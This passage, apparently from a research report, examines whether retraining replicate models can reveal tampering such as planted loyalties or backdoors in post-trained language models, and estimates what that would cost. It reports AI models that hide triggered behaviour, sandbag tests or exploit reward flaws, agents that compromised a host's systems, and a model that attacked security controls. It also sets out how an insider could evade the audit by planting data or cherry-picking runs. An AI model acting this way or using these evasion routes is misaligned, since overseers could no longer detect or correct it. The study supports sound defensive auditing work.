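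The standard deviation is the weakest part of these calculations. Its 95% interval, estimated from the three Greek runs, extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting the 6.3-point difference would take only three runs per group at the lower end of that interval, but about 400 per group at the upper end. A pilot study with three seeds can therefore show that seed variation is a problem, but it is a poor basis for deciding how many more models to train.

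Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not carry out the 11 or 40 runs. They consider only one accuracy difference in their study reliable, a 6.9-point difference associated with a second training phase. It is smaller than the 7.7-point range across their three seeds, but it is based on 15 separately trained models, and a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0008.

Large models are rarely trained many times. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) counts each training run as one observation. Its web-text models have two seeds per design at 300 million and one billion parameters and three at seven billion, and some comparisons use only a single run.

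With three runs in each group, a two-sided rank test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, however clear the difference looks. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, compared two ways of training a small model to repair faulty programs, with three seeds for each. After one round of repairs, the new method had fixed between 18.3% and 19.4% of the programs, and the standard method had fixed 13.9% in all three runs, to one decimal place. There are 20 ways to assign six models to the two methods, three to each, and in two of them one method takes the three highest places. The exact two-sided rank test therefore gives a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10, which is the lowest possible with groups of this size.

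Welch's t-test, which compares the averages and assumes that scores within each group are normally distributed, gave a p-value of 0.004 for the same scores. The rank test gave 0.10, which Zhang and colleagues rightly note is its value when the two groups separate completely, not a null result. The t-test uses the size of the gap between the groups, which the rank test ignores, but three runs per group are too few to check whether the scores are normally distributed. With four runs per group, the rank test's minimum p-value falls to 0.03.

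A developer that still has the exact data and settings used to produce a suspect model can strengthen the audit by training a second model from them with a new seed. With five clean replicates, this makes seven models and 21 possible pairs. By the same counting, if the two suspect models both score above all five replicates, the one-sided p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The developer would train six new models instead of 19. Under the assumptions of the power table, this test would detect the planted six-point shift 88% of the time with the narrow spread and 42% with the wide one, about the same as an upper prediction limit based on 19 replicates.

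The saving depends on an accurate record of the suspect model's training data. If the insider removed the planted examples from the stored data afterwards, the second model, like the replicates, would not have trained on them, and the tampered model would probably pass the test.

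## When replicates are the wrong comparison

The rank test and the prediction interval assume that the replicates show how an untampered model would behave. That assumption fails if the replicates were trained on the same planted data as the suspect model, or if someone chose which runs to release or show. Even sound replicates don't help if none of the test questions triggers the planted behaviour.

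### Three null hypotheses

An auditor can test a suspect model against three null hypotheses, each of which needs a different comparison.

| Null hypothesis | Comparison | Question | What a significant difference can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Answers from a trusted copy of the model | Is this the same model? | Any change, including a legitimate update |
| Same recipe | Replicates trained from the developer's stored recipe and data | Could the recorded recipe have produced this model? | Something happened in this run that the record leaves out |
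| Same recipe with vetted data | Replicates trained on data that someone has checked | Does the model behave as clean data would make it behave? | Planted data, an unrecorded step or a side effect of the vetting |

The same-weights question matters to customers who use a model over the internet and cannot see what the provider is running. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the same prompts to a trusted copy and to the provider's service. They score the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token, then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

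MMD = average similarity among trusted answers + average similarity among the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

The MMD is near zero when both sets come from the same model. To estimate how large it gets by chance, Gao and colleagues repeatedly draw both sets from the trusted copy, so their null distribution includes only the variation from sampling answers. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024.

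A replicate would probably fail this test. The test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 small training steps, even when the fine-tuning data were computer code and the prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia passages. Repeating a whole post-training run with a new seed is likely to change a model more than those 42 steps did. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same approach to models that choose between tools, and given enough samples, its test can detect any difference in how often two models choose each tool.

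To check a same-weights test, an auditor only needs to run one model twice. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compared two runs of an unchanged system and found significant differences at the 5% level in 3 of 52 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce.

The MMD can still be useful in a same-recipe audit because it measures how far apart two models are. The auditor could check whether the suspect model is further from the replicates than they are from one another. To clear a model, the auditor could use an equivalence test, the subject of *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026). The null hypothesis of such a test is that two distributions differ by at least a chosen margin, so rejecting it is evidence that they are closer. Distances between replicates would be a natural basis for the margin.

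### Planted data in the shared training set

If the insider's examples are in the stored data, every replicate trained from that data learns the same preference. In the invented case, the replicates' rates would centre on 58%, like the suspect's. The rank test would flag the suspect one time in 20, as often as it flags an untampered model, and adding replicates would not increase its power. Same-recipe replicates can reveal only differences specific to one run, such as an extra training step that nobody recorded.

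In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used both routes to build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. They built them from the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose training data are public. For some, they altered or added answer pairs in the DPO stage, always under 2.5% of about 378,000, and reran the stage. For others, they gave the finished model a short extra round of training.

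One of the planted behaviours was a preference for Italian dishes. The clean model showed it in 3.0% of its answers to prompts about food. Altering the DPO data raised the rate to 11.5%, and an extra round of training on 256 examples raised it to 12.9%. The researchers tuned the training to make these two rates similar, so an auditor could not tell from the behaviour which method an insider had used.

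Replicates trained from the stored recipe would separate the two cases. If the suspect had an unrecorded extra round of training, the replicates should stay near 3% and the suspect would stand out. If the stored DPO data were altered, the replicates should show the preference too. Szablewski and colleagues ran such replicates for another behaviour, repeating false facts about baking cakes. The clean model's rate was 3.2%, and three runs on the altered data, each with the data in a different order, reached 30.6%, 33.6% and 30.1%. An auditor who compared these three models only with one another would find nothing wrong.

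Vetting the data first would solve the problem if it caught the planted examples, but they can be a small share of the data. The altered pairs about Italian food made up roughly 1.2% of the preference data, or about 4,500 pairs. Szablewski and colleagues found relevant examples in large datasets by having a language model label a sample, training a simple classifier on the labels and running it on all the data. An auditor could use the same method to collect all the training examples about a company's products, but only if they already suspected that company. Reading the examples may also not reveal a trait passed on through subliminal learning.

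The vetted data also have to match the original data in other respects. If the checkers remove every conversation of uncertain origin, the replicates will train on a different mixture, and a suspect model with nothing wrong with it may look unusual by comparison.

Comparing the suspect with its own base model avoids contaminated replicates. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) runs a fine-tuned model and its base on ordinary text and lists the tokens whose scores most often rise after fine-tuning. On models with injected biases, the list contained words related to about a third of the biases, although the method had no information about them. Such a comparison could reveal planted data that every replicate shares, but it also detects legitimate changes from post-training and has no null distribution to separate the two.

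### Removing the suspect data

Once an investigation has turned up a suspicious batch of training data, the developer can measure its effect with two groups of new models:

1. Train one group on everything except the suspicious batch.
2. Train the other on everything except an equal amount of ordinary data, so that it still learns from the batch.
3. Ask both groups the same questions and compare their average rates.

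The developer must remove an equal amount of data from the comparison models because removing any data shortens training and changes the mixture. Parikh's results suggest that this could matter even if the removed data have nothing to do with brands. If the developer compared models trained without the batch to models trained on the full data, it could mistake the effect of a smaller dataset for the effect of the batch.

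The ordinary data should also resemble the batch. If the batch contains most of the shopping advice in the training set, models trained without it would get little practice giving such advice, and their preferences might change for that reason alone. A closer control would keep the shopping questions and replace only the answers. Szablewski and colleagues did the reverse to plant a preference for Italian food. They rewrote the preferred answers in existing pairs and left the prompts and rejected answers unchanged.

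Opoku and Banahene's experiment with leaked test questions is a small example of such controls. Every group was trained on 1,200 examples, so the models given 60 of the 120 test questions had no more training than the comparison models, which were trained on other arithmetic. The researchers fixed the analysis in advance and paired the runs by seed. In the SmolLM model, the leak raised the measured advantage in nine of the ten pairs.

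The effect spread beyond the leaked questions. The contaminated SmolLM models had no larger an advantage on the 60 leaked questions than on the other 60. In a separate experiment with four models, leaking a question raised accuracy by 25 points on its original wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing the two wordings within one model would reveal only about six of the 25 points.

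An auditor could run into the same problem when comparing the suspect model's answers about one company with its answers to matched questions about others. If the planted preference also affects the matched answers, part of its effect cancels out. Comparing the suspect model with models that never trained on the batch avoids this.

Data removal measures the effect of only the batch that someone thought to remove. If the insider spread similar examples across several sources, models trained without the batch would still learn from the rest. The developer could remove each source in turn, but every source would need its own group of runs and add another comparison to correct for. The result also describes the data rather than the suspect model, so the auditor still has to check that the suspect behaves like the models trained on the batch.

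### Releasing the best of several runs

A developer may train several replicates and release the one that scores best. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) classes this as a safe use of seeds, because researchers can tune a seed like any other setting. But the released model is no longer exchangeable with ordinary replicates.

If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the developer released the best of five runs, chosen by the same score the auditor tests, and nobody tampered with anything. The five candidates and the auditor's 19 replicates make 24 models, each equally likely to have the highest score. The released model therefore scores higher than all 19 replicates with probability 5/24, or 21%, instead of the intended 5%.

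Developers more often select on another score, such as accuracy. The average shift in the audited behaviour is then 1.16 standard deviations times the correlation between the two scores. In Feng and colleagues' main set of 20 runs, skill at puzzles had almost no correlation with admitting failure, so choosing the run with the best puzzle score would hardly have changed the admission rate. With a correlation of 0.5, the shift would be 0.58 standard deviations, and a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate would flag about 13% of models with no planted change. A negative correlation would lower the suspect model's score and could hide a planted increase.

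The auditor can make the comparison fair by selecting the replicates in the same way, training five models for each replicate and keeping the best. A set of 19 replicates then requires 95 training runs.

This works only if the developer knows how many runs it chose from. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a study of image-recognition models, points out that researchers may search for a lucky seed without meaning to, because they repeatedly adjust a model and keep whichever version scores better. A developer that made small changes between attempts might honestly report a single run and still have released the luckiest of many.

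### Choosing which replicates to show

If the audited developer trains the replicates itself, it could also choose which ones to show. To pass the rank test with 19 replicates, it needs only one that scores at least as high as the suspect. If the suspect scores two standard deviations above the honest average, the chance that at least one of 19 honest replicates scores that high is 35%. If the developer secretly trains 100, the chance rises to 90%, and the developer can present the high-scoring one with 18 ordinary ones. It could also leave a failed run in the set to widen the prediction interval.

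Selection of this kind can produce false positives in standard tests even when replicates hardly differ. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) simulated what they call seed hacking with 500 runs of one image classifier, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.02 percentage points across runs. They drew ten runs at random, presented the best three as a new method and compared them with three randomly chosen runs. All the runs used the same method, so any improvement was false. A paired t-test found a significant improvement in 141 of 1,000 trials, whereas random selection should give about 50. A looser rule, which counts an improvement when the gap between the two averages exceeds the sum of their standard deviations, found an improvement in 345 trials.

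Reporting the best of several seeds inflates a score, but the inflation grows slowly as more seeds are tried. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measures this inflation in AUC, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. Reporting the best of ten seeds inflated the AUC by 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 by 0.026. The inflation nearly disappeared at 5,000 data points, because all the seeds were estimating the same underlying performance. A longer questionnaire would not protect an auditor in the same way, because the spread between replicates comes from training.

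Pre-registration would make this kind of selection harder. Before the first run starts, the developer and the auditor would fix the recipe, the questions, the number of runs, the seeds and the rule for discarding failures. The developer would then have to report every run, including those that crashed. Drawing the seeds at random after the developer has committed to a recipe would be safest, because the developer could otherwise try out seeds in private and register the ones it liked.

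A list of seeds does not fully determine the results, because of the rounding differences that Feng and colleagues found. A developer could repeat the training run for a registered seed on several hardware setups and keep the result it preferred. The registration would therefore have to cover hardware and software too, and the auditor would need logs or the ability to rerun some of the training. Pre-registration also comes too late for the suspect model, because the developer has already used its seed.

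Some developers could not publish their seeds. Bao and Bindschaedler study training with differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect the people whose data the model learns from. The seed determines the noise, so anyone who knows the seed can undo some of the protection.

### How large planted effects are

Szablewski and colleagues' model organisms give the clearest effect sizes. The table shows how often a clean model and one trained on altered DPO data showed each planted behaviour in answers to 435 relevant prompts. The third behaviour was mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers repeated all three experiments with a one-billion-parameter Gemma model.

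| Planted behaviour | OLMo, clean | OLMo, altered data | Gemma, clean | Gemma, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts about cakes | 3.2% | 30.6% | 2.8% | 30.8% |
| Preference for Italian food | 3.0% | 11.5% | 2.8% | 13.6% |
| Submarines in military discussions | 20.7% | 80.5% | 15.2% | 77.5% |

If clean replicates varied by 4 points, the wider of the two invented spreads, an upper prediction limit from 19 replicates would detect the 8.5-point shift towards Italian food in OLMo about 64% of the time, and the other two shifts almost always. The real noise floor is unknown because the study has only one clean model of each type, and its replicates all contain the planted cake facts. Across seven ways of planting those facts, the highest and lowest of three runs differed by 1.4 to 6.7 points. Some of that difference comes from sampling, since each model answered each prompt only once.

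These figures are a poor guide to what an insider would plant, because the researchers set the strength of each behaviour by adjusting the training, and an insider could choose a weaker one. Other experiments favour visible effects by design. For example, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used seven models from an existing collection, chosen partly because they clearly showed their planted behaviour.

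That collection is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models fine-tuned from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The researchers tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to elicit its behaviour, and every model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

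The original Llama is not a replicate, because it had none of the extra training. A same-recipe control with vetted data would be fine-tuned in the same way, but only on ordinary conversations. Without several such controls, nobody can tell how much of each difference comes from the planted examples, from fine-tuning in general, or from chance.

Sheshadri and colleagues also had an AI agent investigate each model and submit ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Since every model had a planted behaviour, these rates do not measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

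AuditBench follows an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), who asked teams to work out the hidden objective of a single model that had learned to exploit known flaws in the scoring system used during its training. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. This is a reason for an auditor with limited resources to request the data before requesting replicates.

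Kocher and colleagues describe a later game on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, that did include innocent models. The auditors had to find two sandbagging models among three benign decoys and identify the tests affected. They classified only one of the five models correctly. Decoys can reveal false accusations, but three are too few to estimate how often auditors make them.

### Behaviour that appears only on rare inputs

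An average over ordinary questions can hide even a very strong planted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues tested their three OLMo models, which had been trained on altered DPO data, on 1,000 general prompts unrelated to the planted topics. The measured rate of each behaviour was 0.0%.

Suppose the invented model favours the company only when the buyer works for a government, and that its rate rises from 52% to 92% in those cases. If one question in 100 mentions such a buyer, the overall rate rises by 0.4 points. With the narrow spread of 2 points, the audit would flag the model about 7% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest one. If no question mentions such a buyer, the audit has no power to detect the change, however many replicates the developer trains.

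Kane and colleagues studied this problem using matched controls. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to misbehave in one of five ways, for example by leaving out obvious dangers, but only when its instructions implied that nobody would review the answer. For each behaviour, they also trained a control that behaved well in every situation. They then tried ten standard methods of provoking hidden behaviour, collecting 100 answers per model with each method. The misbehaving models and their controls gave the bad responses at indistinguishable rates.

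The auditor therefore needs comparable questions with and without the trigger. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends measuring how often the planted behaviour occurs in each set, because a model may have learned to behave that way all the time. In an audit, the difference between the two rates would distinguish a conditional loyalty from a general preference for the company.

Automated searches can sometimes find an unknown trigger. One AuditBench behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigating agent rarely discovered this by talking to the models. When it had a tool that made the models write the user's side of a conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The tool helped because these models generated users who worked at Anthropic.

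Searching only the suspect for questions can bias the comparison with replicates. If the auditor keeps the topics on which the suspect behaves most strangely, even an honest suspect will probably look extreme on them. Writing new questions on the same topics removes some of the bias, but the topics were still chosen by searching the suspect. To keep the models exchangeable, the auditor would have to run the same search on every replicate and compare the most extreme result from each model.

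Kane and colleagues propose a test that does not require the trigger. They fine-tune the suspect and a control on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, letting only a small fraction of the weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should learn to show it everywhere faster than a model learning it from scratch. With 5% of the weights free to change, all five misbehaving models showed their behaviour more strongly than their controls. Neither model learned anything when too few weights could change, and both learned the behaviour when too many could.

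The auditor must still guess which behaviour to test for, though not when it appears. Replicates could also help here, because clean models may differ in how quickly they learn a behaviour. Kane and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning three times but had only one control for each of the five models, so their error bars leave out variation between clean models. They also did not compare the method with other techniques in a realistic audit.

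## What replicate post-training runs would cost a frontier developer

A post-training replicate costs less than a new model because it starts from the developer's existing base model. The saving depends on how much post-training costs compared with pre-training. At DeepSeek, the cost of post-training rose from about 0.2% of the cost of pre-training in late 2024 to more than 10% a year later.

### The cost formula

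Count the cost of pre-training as 1 and the cost of post-training as r. The final model then costs 1 + r. Each replicate repeats only the post-training and costs r, so k replicates increase the cost of the model by

added cost = k × r / (1 + r)

| Post-training cost as a share of pre-training (r) | Five replicates add | Nineteen replicates add |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 45% | 173% |
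| 50% | 167% | 633% |
| 100% | 250% | 950% |

The rank test needs at least nineteen replicates to reach the 5% level. With only five, the auditor has to assume a normal distribution. If r is 1%, even nineteen replicates add only modestly to the budget. If r is 100%, each replicate costs half as much as the final model, so nineteen cost 9.5 times as much as the final model.

GPU-hours are a better basis for r than the number of calculations. Much of RL consists of generating text, which uses less of a chip's theoretical speed than pre-training does, so the same number of calculations takes more GPU-hours and costs more. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate a run's cost by dividing its number of calculations by the number a chip performs per hour, then multiplying by the hourly price. They assume that pre-training and SFT use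 15% to 35% of a chip's theoretical speed. For RL they give 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. If pre-training ran at 25% and RL at 10%, an RL stage with a tenth as many calculations as pre-training would need a quarter as many GPU-hours.

### Published post-training costs

Some developers of open models have published enough data to calculate r. In the table, only the ratio for DeepSeek-V3.2 comes directly from the developer. The others are calculated from published GPU-hours and count late stages of base-model training, such as the extension to longer texts, as pre-training.

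| Model | Post-training GPU-hours | r | Nineteen replicates add |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 | 0.2% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | Over 10% | Over 173% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 6,600 | 2.7% | 50% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 12,500 | 5.1% | 92% |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 25,200 | 2.3% | 42% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 114,600 | 10.4% | 179% |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training V3 and 2.664 million for pre-training. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, nineteen replicates of the post-training would have cost $190,000. But DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 GPUs would use 5,000 GPU-hours in about two and a half hours. The 5,000 figure almost certainly leaves out the training of R1, the model whose reasoning ability DeepSeek transferred to V3 during post-training.

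A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a much larger post-training budget, more than 10% of the pre-training cost. If that means the original pre-training of V3, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, more than 50 times the amount used to post-train V3.

The most detailed figures are for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours used at each stage. Each model size comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons at length first. The two versions share a round of SFT, which the table counts in the figures for both.

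RL accounts for most of the difference between them. It took about 95,900 of the 114,600 post-training hours for the 32B Think model, because the model had to generate a huge number of answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens. Replicates of a model that gives short answers are therefore much cheaper than replicates of a reasoning model built on the same base.

At $2 per hour, one replicate of the 32B Think model would cost about $229,000. Five would cost $1.1 million and nineteen $4.4 million, compared with $2.4 million for the final model. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a higher figure for the model, $2.75 million, because it counts all 56 days that passed during training, including time lost to instability.

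The team later produced Olmo 3.1 by continuing the RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. That is more than all the RL that Morrison and colleagues count for the 32B Think model. If their totals exclude this extension, it raised r to about 21%, and nineteen replicates would together cost more than three times as much as the final model.

Other published RL runs show that replicating a smaller model does not always take less compute. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. Four repeats would have used about as much compute as the whole study, which reports a little over 400,000 GPU-hours. Training the base model of Olmo 3 7B took about 244,000 GPU-hours, so a 100,000 GPU-hour RL run on a similar model would bring r to roughly 40%, assuming comparable chips.

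By contrast, *CUA-Gym* (2026) reports about 61,000 GPU-hours for an RL run on a model with 397 billion parameters. The run taught one skill, operating a computer from screenshots, and a complete post-training recipe would include several such stages. The compute required depends on the number of RL steps and the length of the answers as well as on the size of the model.

None of these figures comes from a leading closed model. Denain and Wu note that companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. DeepSeek argues in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that open models lag behind closed ones partly because their developers invest too little in post-training. If that is right, r is probably higher for closed models than for most of the models in the table, and the 50% and 100% rows of the first table could apply to them.

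### Specialists, synthetic data and discarded runs

The cost of a replicate also depends on how much of the post-training the developer repeats. For V3.2, DeepSeek first trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, each with its own large RL stage. It then trained the final model on their answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a recipe that uses more than ten specialists as teachers. The final model generates its own answers, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant teacher.

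A developer could reuse the teachers and repeat only the final training run. The replicates would then leave out any chance variation in the teachers and inherit anything an insider had planted in one of them. Repeating everything would avoid both problems, but with ten teachers, nineteen complete replicates would require 190 teacher runs as well as nineteen final runs.

Synthetic training data raise the same issue. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer with AMD chips to generate and filter data for post-training, though Morrison and colleagues warn that these hours are not comparable with hours on the Nvidia chips that trained the models. Replicates of a fixed recipe reuse the stored data, so they don't repeat this computation, but they also don't measure how much the final model would have changed if the data generator had produced different examples.

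Repeating the developer's search for good settings would be more expensive still. The Olmo team ran each post-training stage many times with different settings before choosing the final version. Morrison and colleagues estimate that the final runs took about 138,000 of the 1.78 million GPU-hours the project used for SFT, DPO and RL. A replicate that included its own search of the same size would therefore cost about 13 times as much as one that repeated only the final runs.

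An auditor would seldom need to repeat the developer's search, because much of it tested different data and reward designs, and the results are now part of the recipe. But if the developer released the best of several runs, each replicate would need to be selected in the same way.

### Replicates as a share of research compute

Final training runs are only a small part of what developers spend on research. Of the 8.34 million GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues record for training and developing Olmo 3, 82% went to experiments, failed runs and other development work. Five replicates of the 32B Think model would have added 7% to that total, and nineteen would have added 26%. The team's post-training experiments used about as much compute as 14 replicates would have.

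In the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu report a similar pattern at three companies. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research compute spending when they went public, and Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final training runs from the published models. For OpenAI, Epoch AI combined reports of total compute expenses in 2024 with its own estimates of what the released models cost to train.

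The last two columns of the next table show how much of each company's research compute would have gone to replicates of all its final models. Both columns are calculated with an assumed r of 10%, because none of the three ratios is known.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Five replicates | Nineteen replicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | About $5 billion | 9.6% | 4% | 17% |
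| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 6% | 21% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 10% | 39% |

On these assumptions, five replicates of every final model would have cost OpenAI about $220 million, and nineteen would have cost about $830 million. If r had been 100%, five replicates would have taken 24% of OpenAI's research compute, and nineteen would have taken 91%.

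MiniMax's share of spending on final runs includes a video model whose cost is very uncertain. Without its video models, the share falls to about 12%, and nineteen replicates would take about 21% of research compute, as at Z.ai. Removing them slightly understates that share, because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research spending on video from the total.

Budgets have grown since 2024. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If one post-training run cost a hypothetical $100 million, nineteen replicates would take just under 4% of that. But the $50 billion has to cover serving customers as well as research, so spending on replicates would leave less for customers.

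In an analysis of why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI observed that data centres had kept expanding while the growth of training runs slowed. Each replicate would therefore take up a smaller share of a developer's compute. However, Epoch AI expects training runs to start growing quickly again, so this may be temporary.

### Calendar time and accelerators

Replicates also take time. The 397-billion-parameter run in *CUA-Gym* lasted about five days on 512 GPUs. Nineteen such runs would take about 95 days in sequence, or about five days in parallel on 9,728 GPUs. The run also used 2,000 virtual machines, simulated computers on which the model practised its tasks, so nineteen parallel runs at the same speed would need 38,000.

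A developer with 5,120 spare GPUs could train ten replicates at a time and finish all nineteen in ten days. Even if all the replicates ran in parallel, the set would take at least as long as a single run, and the Olmo 3.1 extension alone took three weeks. The developer could avoid some of the delay by starting the replicates alongside the final run. But it would have to settle the recipe first, and developers often keep adjusting it until late in the process.

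OpenAI has accepted a delay of about two weeks for safety reasons. In July 2026, its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL on the latest models intended for deployment while the company strengthened its research environments. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

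The pause shows that a leading developer can postpone a release for as long as a set of replicates might take. It is weaker evidence that a developer would do so routinely. OpenAI was responding to a serious incident, and it could use the idle accelerators for other work that met its new security rules, whereas replicates would keep them busy.

Replicates could cost less if they shared GPUs. Morrison and colleagues found that the GPUs that updated the Olmo models during RL were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for other GPUs to finish generating answers, so several replicates might share one group of updating GPUs. For the 32B Think model, that group accounted for 27,400 of the 114,600 post-training hours, so eliminating its idle time would save at most about 18% of the total.

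Generating answers to an auditor's questions adds little to the cost unless the questionnaire is very long. If 20 models each answer 1,000 questions with 10,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, they generate 200 million tokens, about 1% of the 18.7 billion that the 32B Think model's RL run processed during its updates. With 1,000 questions on each of 200 behaviours, the total would be 40 billion tokens, more than twice as many as in that RL run.

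### Interventions and interruptions

Engineers sometimes intervene while a large model is training, for example by returning to an earlier checkpoint after a sudden jump in prediction error. If they decide case by case, nobody can repeat the intervention exactly in a replicate. While pre-training V4, DeepSeek found that returning to an earlier checkpoint did not stop these jumps from recurring. It eventually automated the response with software that detects a jump, rewinds training a short way and temporarily changes how the model assigns text to its experts.

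An automatic rule like this is part of the recipe and can be applied to every replicate. The same approach would work for post-training. A developer that expects to train replicates would have a reason to write down, before a run begins, its rules for restarting or stopping it.

Interruptions can introduce a subtler difference. DeepSeek's scheduler may stop any job to make room for a more urgent one. If a job is generating answers for RL when it stops, the short answers are more likely to be finished. If the software discards the unfinished answers and starts them again, the training data contain too many short answers, and the model learns to write less. The system described in *DeepSeek-V4* avoids this by saving each token as it is generated and resuming where it stopped.

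This matters for replicates because they are cheapest to train at low priority on spare GPUs, where interruptions are most frequent. Without DeepSeek's precaution, replicates could write shorter answers than a suspect model that trained without interruption, and an auditor might mistake this effect of scheduling for tampering.

DeepSeek also wrote software that gives identical results however it groups the calculations. In principle, this removes the rounding differences that changed admission rates so much in Feng and colleagues' experiments. A developer could then rerun the suspect model's training once and check whether the weights match, but only if it had used such software in the original training and recorded every random draw, restart and response from outside tools.

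### Securing the extra models

Each replicate of a frontier model is about as capable as the original, so the developer has to protect its weights just as carefully. OpenAI classifies Astra, the model it was preparing in August 2026, as having critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI defines such a model as one that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company requires its strictest security measures for work on Astra, including internal work. With nineteen replicates, the developer would have nineteen more such models to protect, though customers would use none of them.

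The replicates could also behave worse than the released model. In a test of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI presents these as results for two models, and nobody outside the company knows how much replicates of Astra would vary. If this behaviour varies as much as admitting failure does, a developer could train a dangerous replicate while checking whether another model is safe.

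Monitoring reduces that risk but takes additional compute. OpenAI now monitors all RL training that involves tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the compute used to generate the monitored text and actions. Generating answers took about 60% of the post-training GPU-hours for the 32B Think model. With the same proportions, monitoring would add about 12% to the compute needed for each replicate.

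The developer must also decide how long to keep the replicates. Deleting them after the audit reduces the risk of theft, but if someone suspects a different loyalty a year later, the developer will have to train the replicates again for the auditor to test.

### Whether the audit is worth the price

Paying for replicates is easiest to justify for a large developer with a low r. If r is 10%, five replicates cost about half as much as the final model, but only a few per cent of a research budget like OpenAI's in 2024. They can be used to estimate noise floors for hundreds of behaviours. The developer would benefit too, because it spends most of its compute on experiments and needs to know which improvements would recur with a new seed.

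Nineteen replicates are harder to justify than five. In the invented example, going from five to nineteen raises power by only 10 to 15 percentage points but almost quadruples the cost. A developer that can repeat the suspect model's training could do about as well with five clean replicates and one retrained suspect. At an r of 10%, those six runs would add 55% to the cost of the final model, compared with 173% for nineteen replicates.

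The strongest reason not to pay for replicates is that they can fail to reveal tampering if they are trained on the same planted data or if the auditor never tests for the trigger. Checking the training data might catch more tampering for the same money, but nobody has compared the two methods.

The developer may also have to pay for new replicates whenever it changes the recipe. With an r of 10% and Olmo's proportions, applying the monitoring that OpenAI has accepted to the final RL run would add about 1% to the cost of a model, while a single replicate would add 9%.

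### What an audit requirement would have to specify

A law or contract that required replicate runs would have to specify how many, whether the specialist models must be retrained, and whether the audit comes before release. If it did not mention specialist models, a developer could reuse all its teachers and repeat only the final step, which would cost far less but be much less likely to reveal anything. An auditor who asks for replicates after release depends on the developer having kept the base model, the data, the software and a record of every intervention. Keeping these costs little compared with training even one replicate.

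A fixed number of replicates would take a larger share of research compute at some developers than at others. On the figures above, nineteen replicates would take 17% at OpenAI and up to 39% at MiniMax, even with the same r. Developers could instead be required to set aside a fixed share of research compute, but the number of replicates, and so the strength of the audit, would then depend on r. With OpenAI's 2024 proportions, 5% of research compute would be enough for 52 replicates if r were 1%, five if it were 10%, and one if it were 50% or 100%.

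## Cheaper ways to estimate run-to-run variation

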